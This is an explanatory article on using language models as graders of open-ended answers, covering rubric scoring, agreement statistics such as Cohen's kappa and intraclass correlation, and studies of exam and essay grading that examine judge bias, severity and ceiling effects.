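# Language models as graders of open-ended analysis: reliability, ceiling effects and the limits of rubric scores

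## How a language model grades a free-text answer, and how the grader is checked

In LLM-as-a-judge evaluation, a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, grades text that another model or a person has written. Researchers and companies use this method when simpler software can't do the grading, as with legal opinions, summaries of long documents and medical advice. Two good answers to such a task may have hardly a sentence in common, so simpler software can't grade them the way it checks a multiple-choice answer or runs code against tests.

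Language models can grade answers like these faster and more cheaply than human experts can. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, ran 129,770 grading requests through five models in about 24 hours for $237, less than a fifth of a cent per request. It is harder to check whether the models grade well.

### What the judge receives and returns

Researchers call the grading model the *judge*. Its prompt (the text given to the model) contains the question, the answer and a grading standard. The standard can be very loose. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues told their judge to consider factors such as "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail", write a short explanation, and then rate the answer from 1 to 10.

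A *rubric* is a stricter standard. It is a written list of what a good answer contains, and each requirement on the list is a *criterion*. Some evaluations add a *reference answer*, an official or expert solution that serves as the key. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a test of German legal reasoning, gave its judge the exam case, an expert's solution and the answer under review. The judge marked the answer on ten dimensions, such as whether it finds the legal issues and whether it ties the law to the facts. The maximum total is 100 points, and 50 is a pass.

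Most judges return their marks in a fixed format that a program can read, often with a sentence or two of explanation. The explanation helps a person audit the marks, but Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) warn in *Autorubric* that it is an after-the-fact rationalisation and cannot replace human review. Testing the model alone shows little about its reliability, because the same model may grade consistently with one rubric and erratically with another. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) at the research institute RAND therefore built a tool, described in *Judge Reliability Harness*, that stress-tests the model and its rubric together.

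### One question graded three ways

Take an invented question. A city made its buses free in January. By June, bus trips had risen 30% and car traffic in the centre had fallen 5%. Did free buses cut the traffic?

Answer A reads: "Perhaps. Petrol prices may have kept drivers at home in the same months. I would look at traffic in a similar city that kept its fares." Answer B reads: "Yes. The free buses took drivers out of their cars, and that is why traffic fell. Some of the new passengers probably used to walk, though."

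Under *holistic scoring*, the judge gives each answer one overall mark, or one mark for each broad quality such as clarity or depth. It might give A an 8 out of 10 and B a 5. This is quick, but a reader can't tell from the 5 what B got wrong.

In a *pairwise comparison* the judge reads both answers and picks the better one, here presumably A, or declares a tie. Neither answer gets a mark, so the result doesn't show whether either is good. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 45 for ten answers to 4,950 for a hundred. Zheng and colleagues weighed this against the drawbacks of marking each answer separately. A judge may then miss small differences between answers, and the marks are likely to change with a different judge model.

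*Per-criterion grading* asks for a separate verdict on each criterion, and a program then combines the verdicts. When the criteria apply to one particular question, the rubric is a *checklist*. One for the bus question might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names another possible cause of the fall in traffic | +5 | met | unmet |
| Proposes a comparison that would separate the causes | +3 | met | unmet |
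| Notes that new passengers may not be former drivers | +2 | unmet | met |
| States as fact that free buses caused the fall | −4 | unmet | met |
| **Total** | **10 available** | **8** | **−2** |

Now we can see B's failing and the one good point that A missed. Many evaluations send each criterion to the judge in its own request. Rao and Callison-Burch do so to limit *halo*, where an overall impression affects the marks for separate qualities. This can take many requests. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an evaluation of the AI Overviews that Google shows with its search results, used 41,180 criteria to grade 3,474 overviews, with a separate request to GPT-4.1 for each criterion.

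### From verdicts to a score

The usual score is the points that an answer earned divided by the points it could have earned:

score = (sum of the points of all met criteria) ÷ (sum of the positive points available)

Negative criteria reduce the numerator when an answer meets them and are never counted in the denominator. Answer A therefore scores 8/10, or 0.8, and answer B scores −2/10, or −0.2.

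HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical conversations, made this formula familiar. Physicians wrote its criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points, and the negative ones penalise misinformation and harmful suggestions. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, which borrows HealthBench's criteria, 12,218 of the 41,180 criteria describe content that an answer should avoid.

Users of the formula differ in how they treat negative scores. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes a version that changes any score below zero to zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lets the score for a single conversation stay negative and then averages over all conversations. The two bus answers would average 0.4 by the first method and 0.3 by the second. Only the second method lets a harmful answer lower a model's average more than a useless one does. The point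 values are also a choice, and whether the weights change the result has to be tested.

### From counting words to asking a model

Before 2023, automatic grading of free text mostly relied on metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and short phrases an answer shares with a reference text. On open questions, these metrics can give a wrong answer a high score, because "free buses cut traffic" and "free buses did not cut traffic" share most of their words. They can also give a correct answer a low score if its wording differs from the reference. Zheng and colleagues judged these metrics ineffective for the questions they had in mind and proposed using a strong language model as the grader.

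MT-Bench tests how well a language model's judgments match people's. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on subjects from creative writing to mathematics. Six models answered them. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes, and GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model at the time) compared the same pairs. On the opening questions, leaving out ties, GPT-4 and a human picked the same winner 85% of the time, and two humans did so 81% of the time. Results for the follow-ups were similar. The finding that GPT-4 agrees with humans over 80% of the time, as often as humans agree with each other, became the standard argument for using language models as judges.

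The result is narrower than the slogan suggests. With ties counted, GPT-4 and a human agreed on 66% of pairs, and two humans agreed on 63%. Guessing would give 33% with ties and 50% without. Agreement ranged from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, and the six models compared ranged from GPT-4 itself to LLaMA-13B, a small model not trained as an assistant. Comparing two strong models today falls at the 70% end of that range. The votes also recorded which answer people preferred, which may not be the one with the sounder analysis.

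The same paper documented three biases, or two and a suspicion:

- **Answer order.** The researchers showed judges two similar answers and then swapped them. GPT-4 kept to its verdict in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first.
- **Length.** They padded 23 answers by repeating the items of a list in other words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 fell for the padding 91% of the time, GPT-4 only 9%.
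- **The judge's own writing.** GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave its own 25% more. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the paper leaves open whether the effect is real.

GPT-4 also graded wrong answers to mathematics questions as correct. It did so in 14 of 20 trials, which covered ten questions, each tried in both answer orders. The number fell to 3 when GPT-4 first solved each problem separately and then used its own solution as a reference for grading.

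Newer models no longer show some of these biases. In spring 2026, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine companies. On MT-Bench, the correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the answers was below 0.011 for every judge, though the study tried only one set of instructions. The order of the answers still affected some judges. The share of wins going to the first answer was within 0.2 percentage points of 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 19 points away from 50% for the small model Qwen 3 8B.

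### Reliability and validity

Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability of the judges (0.992). When Norman and colleagues ran the same comparisons again, its verdicts almost perfectly matched its earlier ones, so it also repeated its mistakes.

*Reliability* is how far a score stays the same when something that should not matter changes, such as the judge, the occasion or the wording of the instructions. *PReMISE* (2026), a method for auditing rubrics, checks all three by comparing several judges, running one judge repeatedly and paraphrasing the rubric. *Validity* is how far a score supports the conclusion drawn from it, for instance that answer A is the better analysis. A score can be reliable without being valid. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a thermometer welded to one reading, which stays the same whatever the temperature.

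The researchers also asked their seven judges to decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. They made harmless edits to the claims, such as reordering clauses, and edits that mattered, such as deleting a hedge or widening the population that the claim covers. Human annotators decided which edits made a claim overreach. The judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the harmless edits, as they should, so a check that used only those edits would have passed all seven. But they changed their verdicts after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered.

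### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Most validation studies compare the grader's marks with those of human experts, and how good the grader looks depends heavily on the choice of statistic.

Percent agreement is the simplest: the share of items on which judge and human gave the same verdict. Its weakness shows when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose humans and a judge each mark 100 criteria:

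| | Judge: met | Judge: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans: met** | 86 | 4 | 90 |
| **Humans: unmet** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **Total** | 92 | 8 | 100 |

They agree on 86 + 4 = 90 criteria, so agreement is 90%. But a judge that assigned its 92 "met" verdicts at random would still agree on 83.6% of criteria on average, since both verdicts would be "met" on 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8% and "unmet" on 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8%.

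*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.836) ÷ (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.39

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa is low here because, of the ten criteria in the table that humans marked as unmet, the judge also marked only four as unmet. A judge that marked every criterion as met without reading anything would also reach 90% agreement, but its kappa would be 0. If humans and the judge had each marked half of the criteria as met, 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

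Kappa is also lower than raw agreement in real studies. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges mark long research reports against 931 criteria. The judges gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. In one of the medical studies that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews, agreement was 80% and kappa was 0.59.

Some gaps between percentage agreement and kappa are too large for chance alone to explain. Norman and colleagues report agreement on MT-Bench that is 34 to 41 percentage points above kappa, and they attribute the whole gap to chance. But with three possible verdicts and chance agreement of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, and they report about 0.48. Much of the difference is probably because their percentages exclude pairs that humans called ties, while kappa covers all three verdicts.

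Kappa also has critics. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) describes three evaluators who sorted 57 clinical trials by whether the trials had randomised individuals or whole communities. Agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.04. Zec and colleagues call this a paradox and recommend another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which came out at 0.88. Their counts are still a reason to consider kappa. One evaluator put four trials in the rare "community" category, another put six there, and the third put none. The evaluators agreed about the common category, but the data give no reason to trust them on the rare one. When a judge marks strong answers, the rare case is an unmet criterion, which is what an evaluator wants it to catch. It is therefore sensible to publish kappa and AC1 together with the table of counts.

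A single kappa value also does not show whether the grader marks too high or too low. Unweighted kappa treats a mark of 4 where the human gave 5 as no better than a mark of 1. Weighted kappa, which is used for ordered marks, penalises large errors more heavily. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses it for an ordered scale.

### Correlation and intraclass correlation

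When marks run from 0 to 100, exact matches are rare, so researchers use correlation, which measures how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together on a scale from −1 to 1. Constant differences do not affect it. If humans give three essays 50, 60 and 70 and the judge gives them 30, 40 and 50, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the judge marked every essay 20 points lower. This tendency to mark consistently lower is called *severity*, and it matters wherever there is a pass mark. Nagl and colleagues therefore report the average size of the judge's error and a kappa for pass or fail alongside the correlation.

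A few easy cases can also produce a high correlation between raters who disagree on the hard ones. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) looked at 15 marked answers from the Thai bar exam. On 12 of them, all 29 raters, human and model, gave similar marks. On the other three, the human examiners split one against two, and two of the model judges gave marks between the lone examiner's and the other two's. Over all 15 answers, however, those two models' marks correlated highly with the lone examiner's, which made the models seem to share that examiner's reading of the law.

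A high correlation also does not show what a score measures. On 45 German legal answers, the scores from Nagl and colleagues' judge had a correlation of 0.76 with the human reviewers' average mark. METEOR, an older metric based on word overlap, reached 0.72 without assessing legal reasoning. German exam answers follow a fixed template, and the reviewers marked against the same reference solution that METEOR used, so answers worded like the reference tended to get good marks. The sample is small, but the two correlations alone do not show whether either score came from analysing the argument.

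The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) does register severity, at least in the form that BenGER uses. It splits the variation in marks by where it comes from, and reports the share that comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + variance between markers + leftover noise)

If the variance between answers is 100 and the other two terms add up to 25, the ICC is 0.80. If the same markers then grade answers that are closer in quality, with a variance of 25, the ICC drops to 0.50, even though the markers are no worse than before. The coefficient therefore depends on the answers as much as on the people or models marking them, and it will be low whenever scores bunch near the top of the scale (a *ceiling effect*). Other reliability coefficients have the same problem. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM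 Judges* (2026) describes a case where a judge's coefficient is 0.52, and a scorer that made no errors would also get 0.52 on those answers.

BenGER uses the ICC to measure the reliability of the human reviewers' marks, against which the judge is compared. The ICC was 0.84 for the average of three reviewers, which implies roughly 0.64 for a single reviewer. On a typical answer, the highest and lowest of the three marks were 24 points apart, so the judge's average error of 11 points looks respectable. Any agreement figure should be read this way, because a judge can't be expected to agree with experts much better than the experts agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* applies the same test by comparing the judge's kappa with the ten kappas for the possible pairs of its five human annotators.

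### Three questions about a score

The first check is whether judges agree with one another. It is the easiest to run because it needs no human marks, but its result is easy to overinterpret. Han and Kim identified the rubric clauses on which five judges disagreed most and had a model rewrite them. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa for any number of raters, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. The rewrite made the judges interpret the clauses more consistently, though not necessarily as the experts did. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement changed detectably.

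Checking whether the judge applies the rubric correctly requires human marks on the same criteria. A judge's verdict can contradict its own explanation. One HealthBench criterion counts as met only if the answer does *not* ask the user for more information. Han and Kim gave Claude Haiku 4.5 an answer that consisted entirely of such questions. The model correctly explained that the answer failed the criterion, but its verdict was "met".

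Agreement between model judges and human markers cannot show whether the rubric measures the quality of the analysis, because both use the same criteria. Under the bus rubric, an answer that listed ten other possible causes of lighter traffic but weighed none of them would get the full five points from any careful marker. Testing whether the points track good analysis requires evidence from outside the rubric. Researchers can damage an answer and see whether its score falls, ask experts who have never seen the criteria which answer they prefer, or check whether the high scorers also get the right result on a problem with a known answer.

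## Grading national examination answers with and without the answer key

National examinations are useful for testing rubrics because examining boards publish the questions, the points and often an official answer. Lin (2026) used three Taiwanese examinations to test how capable a judge must be once it has that material, and reached the conclusion in the paper's title, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*. The evidence is fairly good for answers that can be checked but limited for essays, and most analysis is closer to an essay.

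Lin built Any-to-Bench, a tool that turns published examinations into tests for language models. A strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads each examination paper once and extracts the questions and rubrics. Cheaper models then do all the grading, which makes sense only if they grade as well as expensive ones.

### The experiment

Lin drew 24 open questions in eight subjects from papers set between 2024 and 2026. Ten require a short answer, four require a drawing (which the models described in words), and ten are labelled "essay", although three of those are mathematics problems. A biology question from Lin's public collection, *taiwan exams*, is typical of many of them. A plant has two different versions of each of two genes, and its offspring appear in the ratio 965:944:206:185. Examinees must explain why the offspring don't follow the ratio that Mendel's laws predict. The answer is that the two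 genes sit on the same chromosome and only occasionally separate. The question is worth two points, and a judge with the key mostly has to check whether the answer gives that reason.

Six model configurations answered all 24 questions: GPT-5.6 Luna, the small model in its family, and Claude Sonnet 5, the middle model in its family, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort (roughly, how long the model works on a problem before it replies). Lin added two control sheets, one empty and one containing the official answers. The second control covers only 16 questions because the boards publish no official answer for the other eight.

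The same six configurations then acted as judges, with no human graders. Each graded all eight sheets three times, which produced 3,456 verdicts (24 answers × 8 sheets × 6 judges × 3 gradings), where a verdict is one judge's mark for one answer in one grading.

Lin's controls came out as they should: the empty sheet scored zero in all 432 gradings, and the official answers averaged 0.990 of full marks. But a judge can pass both controls by noticing a blank page and matching a text against its own copy. They check only the ends of the scale, while the real answers lie in the middle. *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public-law exams, adds two harder controls: the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. Both read like legal writing but deserve few marks.

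### Cheap judges and expensive ones

Luna's answers earned 0.790 of full marks at low reasoning effort and 0.934 at high effort, while Sonnet's scores stayed about the same. When the same models judged, more effort changed the average mark they gave by less than 0.01. Lin also found that differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in marks and differences between judges explained 0.2%. The rest came from particular judges marking particular answers up or down.

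Lin's 95.6% combines the difficulty of the questions with the quality of the writers, because an "answer" here is one writer's response to one question. The figure can therefore overstate how well the judges distinguish between writers. If every judge gave all six writers 0.9 on an easy question and 0.3 on a hard one, the answer would explain all of the variance even though the judges had rated the writers identically. The writers' averages all lie between 0.790 and 0.934, so difficulty may account for a good part of the 95.6%.

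Lin then added six frontier judges by running the top model of each family (GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5) at the same three effort levels. On average, their marks differed from the cheap judges' consensus by 0.030 to 0.039 of full marks. That is within the range for the cheap judges, each of which differed from the consensus of the others by 0.023 to 0.042. The two most expensive judges agreed with each other less than the two cheapest did, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.813 against 0.913.

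This comparison measures the expensive frontier judges against the consensus of the six cheap ones. If a frontier judge detected a mistake that all six had missed, its mark would move away from the consensus and count as a deviation. The experiment therefore shows that the frontier judges mark like the cheap ones, but it can't show whether they mark better.

Studies with human marks find that the choice of judge matters more. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) used a computer-vision exam that 570 students had taken and two people had graded independently. The LLM judges had the rubric and a reference solution. The best judge's marks differed from the mean of the two human marks by an average of 1.64 points out of 35. Among 17 models with downloadable weights, the average error ranged from 2.85 to 7.49 points. Extended reasoning closed about three-quarters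 of the gap between a cheap Gemini model and the best judge, so it helped even when the model had a reference solution.

Weaker judges were also more easily disrupted by a change in the prompt. Habibullah and colleagues added a short preamble that demanded harsh marking and forbade partial credit for code that does not run. The error then rose to 8 points or more for 14 of the 17 downloadable models, and three of them gave nearly everyone zero. The stronger commercial models became somewhat harsher but continued to grade. Lin's judges are cheap only compared with larger models in the same families, and Lin does not establish how far down the range of models the result holds.

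### Taking the rubric apart

To find out which part of the rubric affects the grades, Lin removed the rubric in two steps, using the twelve questions with the most detailed marking schemes. Lin first deleted the criteria and their levels (the descriptions of what earns one point, two points and so on) but kept the official answer. Lin then deleted the official answer too, leaving the judges with only the question and the response. The six judges regraded all eight sheets after each step.

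Removing the rest of the rubric but keeping the official answer had little effect. The ICC was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answer alone, and marks rose by 0.016. Removing the official answer as well made the grading much less reliable. The ICC fell to 0.628, marks rose by 0.074, and the mark given to the official answers themselves fell to 0.957. The judges' reasoning effort also began to matter. Luna's marks differed from the full-rubric consensus by 0.143 at low effort and by 0.114 at high effort.

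With the key, five of the twelve questions clearly separated the writers. Without it, the spread between writers was 108% of its original size on a mathematics question and 102% on a civics question, but 30% to 36% on questions whose answers can be checked only against the key. Lin's explanation is that the judge can work out the first kind of question itself, for example by solving the mathematics problem and comparing results. On the second kind, it sees several plausible responses, cannot rule any of them out, and marks them all generously. This also explains why effort matters again, since a judge without a key has to answer the question before it can grade it. The explanation is convincing, but it is based on only five questions.

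Two features of the design limit the claim that criteria are redundant. First, three of the twelve questions are prose essays with no official answer, so the first step removed all the grading guidance for them, and only nine questions test whether a key can replace criteria. Second, Lin never gave the judges the criteria without the official answer. Criteria often repeat parts of the key ("says that the genes are on the same chromosome: 2 points"). If they do, either one might be enough alone, and Lin would have seen the same result after removing the criteria.

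In *GradeLegal*, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) ran all four combinations on German law exams that experts had graded. They tested 27 models, and GPT-5 did best. The table shows GPT-5's weighted kappa with the experts beside Lin's ICC. The two statistics aren't comparable in size, so values can only be compared within a column.

| The judge receives | Taiwanese exams: six judges with one another (ICC) | German public law: GPT-5 with the expert (weighted kappa) | German criminal law: GPT-5 with the experts (weighted kappa) |
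|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.628 | 0.576 | 0.309 |
| Official or sample answer only | 0.888 | 0.793 | 0.392 |
| Criteria only | not tested | 0.846 | 0.557 |
| Both | 0.880 | 0.911 | 0.599 |

In law, the criteria helped more than the sample answer, both for GPT-5 and for the 27 models on average. These results are uncertain because the public-law scores come from 16 student answers to one case and the criminal-law scores from 71 answers to another, but the criteria still don't look redundant. This is probably because a sample solution to a legal case runs to many pages and doesn't show how many points each step is worth, whereas the key to a two-point biology question contains nearly everything the marker needs.

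Other evidence is closer to Lin's. Habibullah and colleagues found that a cheap Gemini judge marked answers 1.78 points too low on average with the reference solution and 3.30 points too high without it. Removing the guidelines or the point-by-point breakdown changed its average error by at most 0.12. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, agreement among three strong judges (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.77 with full information, 0.57 without the official grading regulation and 0.47 without the model answer.

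An answer key can also make grading worse. One model in the computer-vision study, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, marked far too harshly, and its error fell by 3.12 points without the reference solution, perhaps because it had been marking down any code that looked different from the reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes the same problem in short factual answers: judges with only a reference give low scores to correct answers that the reference leaves out. Judges also don't always follow the key. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), grading became much less reliable when researchers replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones, because the judges relied on what they had learned in training. An examining board's key to a short question is usually right and nearly complete, so Lin's questions test keys under the best conditions.

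### A low coefficient from judges who agree

Lin also sorted the 24 questions into four groups of six by how much marking guidance the boards publish. One group has no published criteria, and five of its six questions have no official answer either. The ICC for that group was 0.466, compared with at least 0.944 for each of the others. Judges seem to disagree far more when they have no rubric.

The ICC was lower in this group because the answers' scores were closer together, not because the judges disagreed more. The gap between the highest and lowest of the six marks for an answer averaged 0.080 of full marks, compared with 0.092 and 0.085 in the two groups with the most detailed rubrics. The standard deviation of the answers' scores was 0.043, compared with more than 0.22 in the other groups. If the scores had been spread as widely as in those groups, with the same disagreement between judges,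 the ICC would have been about 0.96.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* simulates a judge with a constant error rate of 4.72%. The judge's reliability coefficient (KR-20, a relative of the ICC) ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. Reports should therefore give the spread of the scores alongside any reliability figure. The marks also bunched together in Lin's second ablation, which presumably explains part of the fall from 0.888 to 0.628.

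The judges without criteria were also the most consistent of any group when they regraded the same answer, though Lin points out that a judge that gives every answer 0.85 is very consistent too.

### Why longer answers scored higher, and why longer writers did not

Within a single question, longer answers tended to get higher marks. The median rank correlation between length and mark ranged from 0.60 to 0.74 across the six judges. This correlation alone does not show that the judges reward length.

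The comparison between writers suggests that longer answers did not earn higher marks. Sonnet's answers averaged about 520 characters and Luna's about 230, but their average marks were nearly equal, at 0.875 and 0.868. At high effort, Luna averaged 234 characters per answer and scored 0.055 higher than Sonnet, which averaged 538. Luna's marks also rose from the lowest of the six to the highest while the length of its answers hardly changed.

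Lin argues that, among answers by the same writer, length reflects completeness. If a geography question asks for two reasons, an answer that gives both is longer than one that gives only one, and deserves more marks. Differences in length between writers are mostly a matter of style, and Sonnet uses more words to make the same points. Lin calls this Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

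This is probably right, but equal averages don't prove it. A rank correlation ignores the size of the differences. Sonnet could have scored slightly higher on most questions because it wrote more, but much lower on a few that it got wrong. Padding a finished answer with empty words would be a more direct test.

Lin found no sign of self-preference either. Both families of judges gave Sonnet's answers very slightly higher marks than Luna's.

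### The essays

Seven of the questions ask for a composition in Chinese or English, and on these the judges barely distinguished between the six writers. The writers' scores stayed within 0.04 of one another however much guidance the judges had, from a 26-level rubric to none.

The essays may have received similar marks because they are about equally good. The six writers are only two models at three settings each, both models write fluently, and extra reasoning may do little for a short composition. Alternatively, the essays may differ in ways a teacher would notice but the judges can't detect, so any competent essay gets the same good mark.

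Either explanation would produce the narrow band of marks that Lin observed. Telling the two explanations apart requires essays known to differ in quality, and the experiment has none. Nobody marked its essays by hand, and there is no official essay to set the top of the scale. The empty sheet shows only that the judges can detect a missing essay. More judges or more passes wouldn't help, because the marks would bunch in both cases.

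Other studies give each explanation some support. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts, without reference answers. Their marks were generous and often tied, because most responses look strong when a judge sees them alone. That fits the idea that the judges are missing something. But a model can recover part of the ranking when the writers' abilities vary widely. In *Learning to Grade Efficiently* (2026), a study of essays from the IELTS English test, the same prompting method reached a weighted kappa of 0.566 without detailed descriptions of the criteria and 0.485 with them, so here too, more detailed criteria didn't help. Even a model that can separate weak essays from strong ones may still be unable to tell a good essay from a very good one.

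Having several teachers mark the 42 essays without knowing who wrote them would be an inexpensive test, but it has not been done. If the teachers gave the essays similar marks too, the essays are probably similar in quality. If they agreed on a ranking that the judges had not found, the judges missed real differences. If the teachers disagreed among themselves, there is no settled ranking for a judge to find.

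### Analysis that has no key

Lin's title contrasts the rubric with intelligence, but the most useful part of the rubric was the official answer, which an examiner had to work out. Lin acknowledges that an examination includes judgments someone has already made. Usually nobody has made those judgments in advance for a policy memo or an assessment of a company's strategy.

Some parts of an open-ended analysis resemble the mathematics question, because a judge can recompute a growth rate or check whether a conclusion follows from the figures in a table. Lin's second ablation suggests that a judge can grade these parts without an answer key, but only if it is good enough to do the work itself. Other parts, such as deciding which of five risks deserves the most attention, resemble the essays. For these, Lin's experiment offers no evidence that a judge can tell better answers from worse ones.

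Criteria written by an expert are the obvious substitute for a key, but the German results only partly support using them. With criteria alone, GPT-5 reached 0.846 in public law but 0.557 in criminal law, where students wrote at home over several months and their answers were about four times as long. Adding the sample answer raised the criminal law figure only to 0.599. The open-ended task may be the reason, but the two exams also had different graders, and the course instructor had not written the criminal law rubric, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

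Even with a good answer key, graders still have to judge the quality of the reasoning. In the Thai bar exam study, one candidate reached the right conclusions without citing the section of the law that decided one of them. Three examiners with the same model answer and grading regulation gave the answer 1, 7 and 8 points out of 10. They could check the conclusion against the key, but they had to judge how many points to deduct for the missing citation, and grading an analysis involves many such decisions.

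*BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to checking Lin's result against human markers. The study had a model turn the official answers to Brazilian university entrance exams into yes-or-no criteria. Two people and a model judge then used them to mark language models' answers, giving 200 verdicts to compare. For these questions with a key, the judge agreed respectably well with the two people (kappa 0.69 and 0.64), but less well than they agreed with each other (0.82). Most of its errors were too lenient. The study left out the exams' essay.

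A proper check of Lin's judges would use the models' own answers, not student scripts. Nagl and colleagues formally tested whether their judge could replace a human expert in grading German legal solutions. The judge passed on solutions written by people but failed on those written by language models.

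## Twelve judges mark 2,377 student essays

Unlike Lin's study, Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) uses student essays that people had already marked. Like most open-ended analysis, the 2,377 essays have no official answer. The twelve judges ranked them about equally well, but their average marks differed by as much as 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

### Every judge marks every essay

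The set includes 977 practice essays in Portuguese for the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving examination. Each is scored from 0 to 200, in steps of 40, on each of five competencies. The other 1,400 essays come from ASAP, a collection of American school essays published for a competition in 2012. Sunkavalli took 350 from each of four ASAP sets. Two trained people had marked each of these 1,400 essays.

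The judges were six Claude models from Anthropic, three Nova models from Amazon, two Llama models from Meta, and Qwen3 32B. All are older than the Claude models that Lin tested. Each judge marked every essay three times, except Claude Sonnet 4, which became unavailable before it could mark the American essays. The study took 110,571 requests and cost about $460.

All the judges marked the same essays, which researchers call a *crossed* design, so any gap between their averages comes from the judges. In an exam, each marker usually sees only some of the scripts, so a low average can mean a harsh marker or a weak set of scripts.

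Sunkavalli also pre-registered the study by writing down the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data. This makes it harder to present a lucky result as a prediction. Several of the predictions were wrong.

### Severity, and why correlation misses it

One measure of a judge's severity is the gap between its average mark and the average human mark. Llama 3.3 70B gave the Brazilian essays 30 points more than the human markers did. The other eleven judges gave lower marks than the humans, by between 23 points (Nova 2 Lite) and 189 points (Claude Sonnet 4.6).

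In the real ENEM, two people mark each essay. According to Agência Brasil, the state news agency, a third person marks it if the two totals differ by more than 100 points. Of the 66 pairs among the twelve judges, 17 differ by more than 100 points on average.

The judges' correlations with the human marks do not show this. All twelve lie between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 3.3 70B, the most lenient judge, has a correlation of 0.50, and Sonnet 4.6, the harshest, has one of 0.53.

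The reason is that a constant difference doesn't affect a correlation, though it can decide who passes. In this invented example, judge Q gives every essay exactly 200 points less than judge P does:

| | Human | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 480 | 520 | 320 |
| Essay 2 | 560 | 480 | 280 |
| Essay 3 | 640 | 680 | 480 |
| Essay 4 | 720 | 640 | 440 |
| **Average** | **600** | **580** | **380** |
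| **Correlation with human** | | **0.76** | **0.76** |

The calculation uses only how far each mark is from that judge's own average, so the 200-point gap does not affect the result. But with a pass mark of 600, P passes the same two essays as the human, while Q passes none.

In each set of American essays, the average marks of the two trained human markers differed by 1% of the scale or less. The gap between the highest and lowest of the eleven judges' averages was 15% to 33% of the scale, and every judge was harsher than the humans on every set. Eleven judges are more likely than two people to include an extreme one, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which depend less on the number of markers. The judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times the humans'.

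A model's severity can also vary with the essays and with how it is asked to mark them. Llama 3.3 70B was lenient with essays in Portuguese but marked the American essays below the humans by an average of 19% of the scale. Some judges became much harsher, and others more lenient, when asked for one overall mark on the Brazilian essays instead of five separate ones.

The Brazilian human marks are a weak standard. They come from websites where students submit practice essays, with one mark per essay and no record of who gave it. The claim that most judges are harsher than humans depends on those marks, but the 219-point gap between judges doesn't. Noise in the human marks also lowers the correlations. On the American sets, the best judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.69 with one trained marker, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 between the two trained markers.

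### Does severity change which judge looks best?

Sunkavalli expected correcting for severity to change the judges' ranking, and tested this with weighted kappa, which falls when a judge is consistently too harsh. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's offset on half of the essays, subtracted it from that judge's marks on the other half, and ranked the judges by kappa before and after the correction.

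Sixteen of the 66 pairs of judges swapped places in the ranking, but the largest swap was only 0.029 in kappa. When Sunkavalli shuffled the corrections among the judges at random, 95% of the shuffles produced swaps of up to 0.107. The study therefore did not show that severity changes the judges' ranking.

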